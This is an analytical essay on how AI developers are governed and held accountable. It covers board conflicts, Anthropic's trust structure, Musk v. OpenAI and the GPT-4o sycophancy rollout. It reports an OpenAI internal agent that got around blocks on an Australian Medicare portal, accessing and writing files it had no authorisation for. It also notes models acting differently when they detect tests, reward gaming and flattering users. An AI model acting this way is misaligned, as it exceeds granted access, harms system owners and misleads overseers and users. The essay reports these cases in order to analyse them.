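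When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the board and Unilever settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble", since the board hurt investors and also brought about what it had wanted to prevent.

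OpenAI is their second case. Its nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all of the company's 770 employees revolted, and as a result he returned and most of those directors lost their seats. Several researchers known for their concern about safety later left, some to start potential competitors. If the directors meant to make OpenAI safer, they probably made it less safe.

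But they may not have acted for the sake of safety. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. One former director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, which is compatible with either explanation.

The Ben & Jerry's evidence has a weakness as well. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, says that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the boycott announcement. But in January 2022 investors also sold Unilever's shares because of its failed bid for the consumer health business of GSK, a drug company, so the ice cream can't account for all of it. (Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

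Three cases, two of them failures, are too few to estimate how often guardians fail. Guardians who quietly talk a company out of something reckless also go uncounted, because no public crisis follows. OpenAI's nonprofit did achieve something after its defeat. The attorneys general could extract 20 concessions from OpenAI because it had begun as a charity, whereas an ordinary company would have had no reason to ask their permission.

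The argument is more useful as a warning about when to intervene. Suppose that blocking a dangerous model would spare the public $10 billion in expected harm, but that a failed attempt would lead to more compliant guardians and add $5 billion in harm later. If $q$ is the chance that the block holds, intervening helps only if

$$10q > 5(1-q), \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Guardians who think $q$ is one half should act. If the staff's ability to leave has actually reduced $q$ to one fifth, their attempt adds $2 billion of expected harm. OpenAI's board may have made this kind of mistake in 2023.

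An investors' veto lowers $q$ further. Fried and Reiter call the one that Anthropic had before its share sale a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that he expected guardians to back off if investors really disliked their plans. That protects investors from double trouble but makes the guardians more likely to do too little, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. They add that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little, because rivals without guardians would take the business that the cautious companies gave up. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, did not install guardians there.

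### Amoral drift

The more familiar danger is that a company run on ethical principles gradually abandons them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift," and their explanation doesn't depend on shareholders being greedy.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because he plans to cut safety testing. A shareholder who would give up $10 a share to prevent the resulting harm would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if she has one chance in ten thousand of affecting the outcome, she feels responsible for very little of the harm, while she would gain the full $10 on each share. Thousands of decent shareholders may reason this way and sell the company to someone they all disapprove of. Directors who want to keep their jobs may cut the testing first, so that the bidder has no gain to offer shareholders.

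Anthropic's structure mostly prevents a takeover through share purchases. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and no say in choosing the trust's four directors.

The Harvard chapter therefore looks for drift among what it calls "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own shares. It doubts that PBC status would have saved OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's share sale offers new evidence about its suppliers. According to Zinner, Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, in shares without general voting rights. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. These suppliers can have influence without votes because their contracts govern when Anthropic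 can draw on promised financing, which deliveries release payments, and what happens if it fails to pay the rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

Anthropic's board could come under financial pressure to release a model even if nobody pushes it to. The company has committed to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from the end of September 2026, nearly all of it for computing, and roughly $900 billion over a longer period. It owes that money even if the board delays a model. For now the share sale has made delay easier to afford, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from it, enough to cover those commitments for more than a year and a half at the first year's rate. If the cash runs down and the commitments keep growing, a majority of disinterested directors may find that the company can't afford to delay a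 model.

### What the board doesn't know

Directors can balance only the interests they know are at stake. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, accepts that Anthropic's trust and its PBC status shield the board from the market. He credits the company with writing serious rules for itself and explaining how it applies them, but thinks its monitoring is still vulnerable. Companies tend to suppress bad news. Gadinis writes that in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to the crypto exchange FTX in 2022, insiders knew well before outsiders did.

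The problem may be worse at an AI developer because the insiders may not know either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as its Claude models write most of its code. So Gadinis turns to independent evaluators, which Anthropic has begun to develop. In agency theory, this is a hidden-action problem inside the company, with the board as the principal and the managers as its agents.

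An evaluator's report could also give the directors' legal duties more force. The PBC statute protects only informed decisions, and directors who knowingly ignore a warning about a serious danger risk a finding of bad faith. A company can't exempt its directors from damages for bad faith, and a written warning makes it much harder for them to claim they didn't know. The report should go straight to the board or the trustees, since managers who receive it first could soften it. It would help the public more if outsiders could read it too, because under the statute only the directors and stockholders with enough shares to sue could act on a bad report.

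### What the jury in Musk v. OpenAI decided

Elon Musk tried, as a donor, to enforce OpenAI's original promise. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, and in 2024 he sued Altman and the company for turning it into a commercial venture. By the time of the trial, he was asking the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust, as Fortune reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

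On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in California took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The verdict covered his two main claims, that OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. His claim that Microsoft had helped them also failed.

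The jury never decided whether OpenAI had kept its promise or ruled on the company's defense that Musk had behaved badly himself by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and said he would appeal, the Daily Journal reported in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

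A ruling for Musk would have shown that a large donor can hold an AI charity to its purpose, but it would not have helped people who had given OpenAI nothing. Leaving enforcement to private plaintiffs also has a more general problem, because those who can afford such a lawsuit often have something else to gain from it. Musk, for example, owned a competing AI company.

### Principal, beneficiary or neither

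None of these structures makes the public a principal. The public can't choose, instruct or dismiss the directors, and the people who can are mostly founders, trustees and board members who choose one another. Fried and Reiter aptly describe guardians as "agents without principals", though the guardians have a purpose to serve, and at OpenAI the attorneys general can hold them to it.

The phrase "beneficiary without standing" fairly describes the public's position in relation to OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors hold their powers for a charitable purpose, their agreement with California refers to "public beneficiaries", and the state enforces the directors' duty because the beneficiaries can't. The phrase doesn't fit OpenAI's business, where the restructuring agreements create the directors' duty on safety, and the public benefit corporation statute gives outsiders no claim of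 their own.

Even calling the public a "beneficiary" is too strong in Anthropic's case. Under the PBC statute, directors owe no duty to the people they affect. Ordinary trusts have beneficiaries who can sue, but according to the Harvard chapter, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and needs no beneficiaries. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. According to the chapter, these plaintiffs might sue trustees who damaged the company, but would be very unlikely to sue trustees who let it make money in dangerous ways.

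Google's directors owe the public no fiduciary duties. They must still obey the law, and the company may have to compensate people it injures.

A Californian who thinks OpenAI is neglecting its mission can complain to the state's elected attorney general, who can sue the company. If she thinks the same of Anthropic, she needs $2 million in shares to sue, and the case would probably be slow. A person in Kenya can't vote for the attorney general and probably owns no shares in either company, although both say they are working for humanity.

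## One incident judged under each framing

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September. Australians had a complaint against the company, but they can't vote for California's attorney general. The damage was slight and neither side disputes the main facts, so the incident is convenient for testing whether the choice of framing changes what should be done.

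### From June to September

On 18 June OpenAI's researchers had a model look up Australian spending on medicines. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in his *Press conference* (2026) that the portal blocked the model's requests, but the model got around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI had not given this internal model the safeguards it puts on its public products.

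No medical records appear to have been exposed. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the files held aggregated statistics and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI's agents had also reached three other government systems in June, and by October the company had given notice of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

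OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had written it up by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

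The government wasn't quick either. Services Australia read the email, which offered a briefing, on 11 September but didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

OpenAI apologized within the week. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again to a parliamentary committee. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, and promised a new AI safety regulator.

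### A principal kept waiting

If OpenAI was acting for the Australian public, its main wrong was staying silent. An agent has to volunteer facts the principal would want to know, and waiting for a complete account is a poor excuse for delay. An accountant who discovers that a trainee has been through a client's private files should ring the client that day and send the full report later.

This covers only part of the delay, though. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach as soon as it noticed, the report might have come 55 days after the breach. To shorten those 55 days, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents while they worked.

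A principal could demand the agent's records and an explanation, and could dismiss the agent if the answers were bad enough. Albanese had no right to do any of this. He telephoned Sam Altman and expressed disappointment. Australia had never appointed OpenAI to do anything with the portal. The company did launch an infrastructure and training program in the country in December 2025, which OpenAI (2025) presented as work with local partners, but it did not agree to act for Australians by offering to train them. Australians are OpenAI's principals only if its promise to serve humanity makes everyone a principal. Only one attorney general signed the 2025 agreement in his people's name, and he signed for Californians.

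Australians' own government is much closer to being their agent, yet it told them about the incident 13 days after one of its agencies had read the email. Albanese told reporters that the government had spent the time establishing the facts, which is similar to OpenAI's excuse.

### An intruder and an owner

Critics who regard the public as an outsider would start with the break-in rather than the silence. Because Services Australia owns the affected portal, it is the obvious party to complain and could seek the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the system. An ordinary Australian whose records stayed private has lost nothing that a court would compensate. The delay would matter mainly if it had made things worse, for example if a criminal had found the same weakness while OpenAI was preparing its account. Albanese said the evidence showed no wider compromise of the agency's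 network.

Compensation on this scale would give OpenAI little reason to change. Bot Mutiny links to a report that OpenAI estimates the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, or over $182 million a year. Suppose each intrusion costs its victim $3 million. If avoiding damages were OpenAI's only motive, the review would have to prevent about 61 intrusions a year to pay for itself. Gabriel Weil's proposed punitive damages for small accidents would strengthen the incentive, since this accident could easily have been worse. If courts added $27 million to each award, the review would have to prevent only about six intrusions a year. But Australian courts generally reserve punitive damages for conscious and contemptuous wrongdoing, so a company that failed to notice what its software was doing might not have to pay them.

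Foreigners have fairly good legal recourse under this framing. An Australian court could hear a claim about damage done in Australia and would normally apply Australian law, though Services Australia might need an American court's help to collect any money awarded.

### Who was on the list?

Under stakeholder theory, OpenAI made its mistake before the model made its first request. The company gave a model without the usual safeguards access to the live internet, apparently without enough thought for the people who run websites. Services Australia is plainly a stakeholder under Freeman's definition, since OpenAI's decision affected it. The researchers and officials who rely on the portal are stakeholders too, whether or not they are American.

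The usual remedies are consultation and impact assessment, but neither fits this case well. OpenAI's researchers had not chosen the portal as a target, so nobody at the company would have thought to consult Services Australia in the spring. In an impact assessment, the company could have considered website owners as a class and asked what would happen if a site refused a model access. The sensible result would probably have been a fixed limit, such as automatically stopping a run after a site has refused access several times.

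Stakeholders also lacked a forum, since they can't sue OpenAI's directors. The parliamentary hearing was the nearest substitute. Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, complains that OpenAI made its commitments, including one to report incidents immediately, after the event and "only when a parliament asked for them".

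### Trust, and a site near Sydney

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had "work to do to rebuild trust with the Australian people", which is the language of the social license. A late email to a general inbox had damaged the company's credibility. Anyone could complain about that, but only people able to obstruct OpenAI could do much about it.

Australians could obstruct OpenAI's plans in their country, which included a very large data center campus near Sydney (Mitchell, 2025, *OpenAI unveils nationwide AI push & skills drive for Australia*). After the breach, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) described closer scrutiny of data center approvals and of the industry's social license. But delaying the campus would not have added safeguards to a model running elsewhere. Australians would also have had less to bargain with if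 OpenAI had planned to build in New Zealand instead.

Political acceptance can return quickly. Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" on 24 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that five days later he described OpenAI as very constructive and open since the disclosure. He may well have been right, but a prime minister's good opinion is not the same as the public's.

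The social license framing also has a timing problem. OpenAI's social license was unaffected until September, when the company admitted to the incident and faced the whole reaction. A rival with worse practices and no internal review would have kept its reputation.

### A license with conditions

Traditional utility rules on price and access would help as little here as they did after the Hugging Face attack. A wider form of utility regulation that attaches safety conditions to a license to operate fits much better. The wrong would be a breach of those conditions, and a regulator would bring the complaint without waiting for a victim to prove a loss. It could send inspectors, impose fines or suspend the license. The conditions would have to cover a company's internal work as well as its products.

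Who a regulator protects depends on its country. An American commission would normally look after American customers. Australia can set rules for companies that want to do business there, and could require them to behave properly toward Australian computers wherever the companies' own computers are. A company with no Australian business could ignore such a condition more easily. Public ownership would do still less for Australians, since a nationalized OpenAI would answer to American voters.

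| Framing | The wrong | Who may complain | Main remedy | Are Australians covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Keeping the principal in the dark | The principal | Records, an account, dismissal | Only if humanity is the principal |
| Third-party harm | The break-in | Services Australia | Compensation | Yes, if they suffer a loss |
| Stakeholder theory | Planning the run without regard to website owners | Anyone affected | Impact assessment, consultation | Yes, but without a forum |
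| Social license | Losing credibility by late notice | Anyone, though few can obstruct | Withheld acceptance | Yes, while OpenAI wants something there |
| Utility-style regulation | Breaking license conditions | The regulator | Inspection, fines, suspension | Yes, under an Australian regulator |

### Where the answers meet

All five framings favor prompt disclosure, but they differ on who should be told. If the wrong was an intrusion, OpenAI could have met its duty by privately telling Services Australia in August, so that the agency could repair the portal. A regulator would also want to be told, in case other companies had the same problem. A principal is entitled to the facts, and the social license depends on the wider public hearing them, so a confidential report would not have been enough under those two framings.

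Every framing also supports outside inspection, because under each one somebody must notice the breach first. At the hearing, Anthropic said a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems. That may be true, but Australians have only the company's word for it.

The reason for combining disclosure with inspection is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a company has privately discovered an incident. Reporting it would cost $a$ in repairs and bad publicity. Hiding it would cost $b$ if it came out, which would happen with probability $q$. A company interested only in money reports the incident if

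$$a \le qb.$$

If $a$ is $20 million and $b$ is $80 million, it will stay silent unless the chance of exposure is at least one in four. For an incident recorded mainly in the company's own logs, the chance could be far lower. Inspectors raise $q$, and penalties for silence raise $b$. Legal protection for companies that come forward lowers $a$. (OpenAI came forward before any law clearly obliged it to, so either it put $q$ fairly high or it wasn't thinking only about money.)

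Australia's review touched on all three. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting within a time limit and explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. The government is also considering a duty to allow independent evaluation of models.

### Where they part

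Only the framing in which OpenAI harmed an outsider leads directly to compensation, because Services Australia would need to show just the break-in. It might also recover its losses as a betrayed principal, but it would first have to show that OpenAI had undertaken to act for it. The other three framings lead to apologies, conditions or fines, and a fine goes to the treasury.

Public control separates them further, since only the agency framing or outright public ownership would let the public direct OpenAI's work.

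The choice of framing matters most for the power to stop the activity. Suppose Australia had learned of the breach in June and wanted OpenAI to keep its internal models off the live internet until the company could monitor them properly. A principal could order this, and so could a regulator whose powers covered internal tests. A court might grant Services Australia an injunction, but it would probably protect only the agency's own systems and not those of other countries. Stakeholders could ask OpenAI to stop, and opponents of the Sydney campus could threaten to block it. OpenAI would then have to decide whether it valued the campus more than keeping its models on the live internet.

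### The law that applied

In June 2026 no Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. Australian privacy law requires organizations to disclose serious breaches of personal information they hold, so any duty would have fallen on Services Australia, and no personal information is known to have been involved. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. But those reports go to a Californian agency, and the law's definition mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it probably didn't include the Medicare breach.

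Criminal law was not much more useful. Australia's federal criminal code punishes people who intentionally access restricted data when they know they are not authorized. A company can commit the offence through its employees, agents or officers, but software is probably none of these, even if the industry calls it an agent. Prosecutors would have had to find the necessary knowledge in a person or in the company's culture. Several Australian AI experts called for charges anyway. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

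The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The proposed offence fits the third-party framing because it amounts to a negligence rule with criminal penalties, and the prosecutor would not have to show that OpenAI owed anyone loyalty. It would also remove the excuse that nobody at the company knew. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge to be criminally liable as well, because he thinks it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

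The rest of the plan treats developers most like licensed utilities. The government says its new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government is also considering six obligations for developers, including security controls at every stage of development and rapid notice of incidents. The six do not include compensation for victims or any public say in what the companies build. Developers would have to notify the government, which has released the review's recommendations but not its findings. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated it.

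## Whether developers' incentives are an alignment problem

When OpenAI's model got around the blocks on the Medicare portal, it did something nobody at the company had asked it to do. AI researchers call this misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what the relevant people want. Critics now also call companies misaligned. They argue that the word fits a developer that cuts testing to beat a rival, so developers' incentives are part of the alignment problem.

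### Three claims in one phrase

The complaint that developers' incentives are an alignment problem can mean three things. The causal claim is that these incentives lead developers to build AI systems that serve the public badly. The analogical claim is that the company is itself a misaligned agent, like a chatbot that has learned the wrong goal. The definitional claim is that aligning AI, properly understood, includes aligning whoever develops it.

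The causal claim does not depend on the developer being the public's agent. A farmer paid by the ton will use more fertilizer than the people downstream would like. We can trace the resulting algae in the river to how buyers pay him, even though he does not work for the people downstream.

The analogical claim does need such a relation. A man who drums while his neighbor tries to sleep has goals that conflict with hers, but nobody would call him misaligned. If she had hired him to look after her baby and he drummed instead, the word would fit, because he would have taken on her goal and then failed to pursue it. On a weaker reading, an agent is anything that we can usefully describe as pursuing goals. A company is an agent in that sense, but so is the drummer, and calling the company "misaligned" then means only that it wants something the public doesn't.

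Whether the definitional claim is true depends on what aligning an AI system involves, and researchers have given quite different answers.

### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) criticize most definitions of alignment for not specifying whose goals count. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, once defined an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants. A system that helps its operator harm strangers could meet that definition. Other researchers write about "our" goals without explaining who "we" are.

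Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it serves the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it also makes them more politically polarized. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he never wanted this. His instructions were too narrow, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another version, he finds out and carries on. The system is then doing what Mark wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The software and the damage could be identical in both versions, so an outsider who doesn't know what Mark wants can't tell which kind of failure has occurred.

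Korinek and Balwit's account of social alignment rests on externalities, so it offers little support for the analogical claim, although they at one point call society the principal. In their idealized benchmark, society builds and runs the AI system itself, which amounts to public ownership. They describe real-world society as imposing norms on operators through custom, law and taxes. Those norms don't make operators society's agents, just as a state doesn't hire a polluter by taxing it.

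Social alignment also requires society to have goals, and those goals may not be consistent. Suppose the public must choose between releasing a model now, testing it for six more weeks, and never releasing it. A third of people prefer the options in that order. Another third prefer testing, then no release, then immediate release. The rest prefer no release, then immediate release, then testing, because they think six weeks of tests would only make the model seem more trustworthy than it is. Two thirds of the public then prefer immediate release to testing, two thirds prefer testing to no release, and two thirds prefer no release to immediate release. Whichever option the developer chooses, a majority would prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining people's rankings that meets a few modest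 conditions will sometimes run into such inconsistencies, unless one person decides everything.

Korinek and Balwit settle for a more limited standard, under which an AI system violates social alignment only if it makes choices that society generally agrees it should not make. People agree on some of the most important questions, such as avoiding human extinction. They also agree to leave companies free to do many things. If one developer's system takes customers from another, the loser suffers a large external cost, but the winner's system is still socially aligned because our norms permit competition. Much of what developers do for money is therefore not misaligned on this account.

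The account also gives a reason to doubt the definitional claim. Society can impose norms directly on AI systems as well as on the companies that run them. Korinek and Balwit point out that regulators can check a lending algorithm for bias more easily than they could check individual loan officers. A bank indifferent to fairness might then run a fair lending system because it had to. If so, an AI system can be socially aligned even when its operator is not. A defender of that claim could reply that an indifferent bank will look for ways around the rule, particularly if it does the testing itself. This is a good reason to worry about the bank's incentives, but it is a version of the causal claim.

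### Four parties

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long report mostly by researchers at Google, describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favors one party at another's expense. If it manipulates lonely users into longer conversations because its developer profits from them, it favors the developer over the user. If it spreads false stories because they hold people's attention, it favors the developer over society. It can also favor society over the user, for example by restricting users too much for the sake of national security. An assistant can also malfunction and hurt people without benefiting anyone.

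In all these cases, it is the assistant that is misaligned. Gabriel and his co-author Geoff Keeling treat developers' incentives as a cause, warning in the chapter that companies may cater too closely to what users like "to create a winning product". They also ask how to bring developers' own goals into line, which is a step toward the definitional claim. But their list of failures doesn't depend on the public having appointed anyone.

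Much depends on what counts as "disproportionately". Suppose an assistant earns its developer $5 a month from each user and wastes $1 worth of the user's time. Somebody has to decide whether that is a fair exchange for a useful service or a small act of exploitation. Gabriel and colleagues would leave the answer to principles chosen through a fair public process, though they acknowledge that developers now choose many of these principles privately. The developer's profits seem to count for little in the moral assessment. If strong privacy protections pleased users but deprived the company of data it needed to stay in business, the assistant might be "value-aligned but not commercially viable". A company can't be expected to build many products like that, which restates the causal claim from the company's side.

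### Does everyone affected count as a principal?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, comes closest to treating the public as a principal. LaCroix describes three axes along which an AI system can be misaligned: objectives, information and principals. Police forces, for example, have used software to predict where crime will happen. The software's objective is faulty because it learns from arrests, which are a better measure of where officers have been than of where crime occurs. It sends more officers to neighborhoods with many past arrests, the officers make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. Residents can't inspect the software, which is a fault of information. The software may also serve the police department's interests at the residents' expense, which is a fault of principals.

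LaCroix argues that a fair procedure for choosing an AI system's goals may not be enough, because fixing one fault needn't fix the others. Even if everyone accepted the procedure, the system might still optimize a poor substitute for the goal they chose, and outsiders might be unable to check.

The difficulty is that LaCroix counts some people as principals who don't meet the paper's own definition. The paper defines the alignment problem as one that arises when a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent. It then counts two overlapping groups as principals: "shareholders", used unusually broadly to include companies, regulators and users, and "stakeholders", who include anyone the system affects. A woman who lives in one of the over-policed neighborhoods is therefore a principal, though she has delegated nothing to the software. LaCroix's 2022 paper on language and alignment broadens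 the problem in a similar way. It starts with a principal who "appoints" an agent and later extends the problem to decisions made "on behalf of, or that impact, another entity". The words "or that impact" would again make Arrow's careless driver an agent.

Citing this account to prove that the public is OpenAI's principal would be circular, but LaCroix isn't trying to prove that. The agent in the 2026 paper is the AI system, and the paper's main conclusion is that alignment requires institutions to settle whose interests count. That conclusion still holds if we replace "principals" with "people whose interests matter", but the new wording no longer suggests that a developer has betrayed those people.

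The policing example makes the step look better justified than it is. Residents pay for the police and elect the officials who oversee them, so they are already principals of the organization that runs the software. ChatGPT's non-users have no such connection to OpenAI.

The 2022 paper also reports a version in which the developer is the agent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "first principal-agent problem" between the sponsor of a project to build superintelligence and the people who carry it out, and noted that the sponsor could be all of humanity. This would directly support the analogical claim if humanity had sponsored the project, but investors sponsored OpenAI and Anthropic. A tax-funded laboratory would fit Bostrom's description much better.

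LaCroix also predicts that alignment will get harder as AI systems become more general, spread into more settings and affect a wider variety of people. It was comparatively easy for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because its task was narrow and its makers could specify success. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, owned DeepMind when DeepMind built AlphaFold, so a profit-seeking owner doesn't automatically produce a harmful system. Harm is more likely when what the public wants is hard to measure and the company measures something else.

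### Contracts with gaps

Economists have studied that kind of trouble for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function that guides an AI system's training to a contract with an employee. A perfect contract would specify what the employee earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because nobody foresees everything, drafting costs money, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle back to the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

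Gaps do the most damage when a job has one part that is easy to measure and another that isn't. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test practice and less on teaching pupils to solve unfamiliar problems. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that a fixed salary may be better, even when test scores are available. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI, arguing that designers may need to weaken a reward that works well, or leave it out, if they have no good way to reward the other things they care about.

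Human contracts have gaps, but they work because law and custom fill those gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot will knock the vase over, since its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human mover paid by the box will walk around it because he knows he may have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult norms outside their reward functions.

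This is some of the best support for the analogical claim. A profit target resembles a reward function in that it leaves out most of what people care about, and law, reputation and employees' consciences supply part of what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call Google an artificial agent in passing. They suggest that after its photo software labeled Black people as gorillas, the company had reason to care because its customers, staff and advertisers cared.

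Suppose a neighbor's vase stands in a mover's path. The mover must walk around it, even though the neighbor never hired him. Norms from outside a contract can require an agent to respect people who are not its principals. In the same way, a company's goals can be dangerously incomplete even if the company is not the public's agent.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), three days later.

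OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring replies they write and making high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

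An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the score for a reply is

$$(1-w)\,q + w\,a,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the reply, $a$ is how much users approve of it, and $w$ is the weight on approval. A candid reply has a quality of 8 and an approval of 5, and a flattering one has a quality of 5 and an approval of 9. The candid reply wins as long as

$$8 - 3w > 5 + 4w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

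Suppose the weight starts at 0.2, and three teams each propose a change that adds 0.1. Each team tests its change alone, at a weight of 0.3, and finds that candor still scores higher than flattery, 7.1 to 6.2. With all three changes, the weight is 0.5 and flattery scores higher, 7 to 6.5.

OpenAI's review could have caught the problem before release. The company's standard test results generally looked good, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet use their work. A small group of users then tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the version anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

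Afterwards the company promised to block releases over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when the metrics looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

These are sensible repairs for the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. OpenAI could easily count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it had no comparable measure of whether a conversation had benefited the user.

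### What OpenAI wanted

There is fairly good evidence that rewarding approval helped make the model flattering, though OpenAI called its assessment an early one. The evidence that commercial pressure led to this is weaker.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled them after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI says users liked the update. Return visits matter more to a business than approval does, so the difference between the two accounts hints at a commercial motive. But people also return to a tool because it helps them, and a company that sincerely wanted to help might have interpreted the test results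 the same way.

The Decoder describes intense economic pressure on OpenAI, and reports that its head of product declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, when the company was aiming for 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The Code Orange came six months after the April update, so it can't explain why OpenAI released the update. The update, in turn, came too late to explain one of the first signs of trouble. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which carries the Times report, says that in March Sam Altman and other executives received a flood of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

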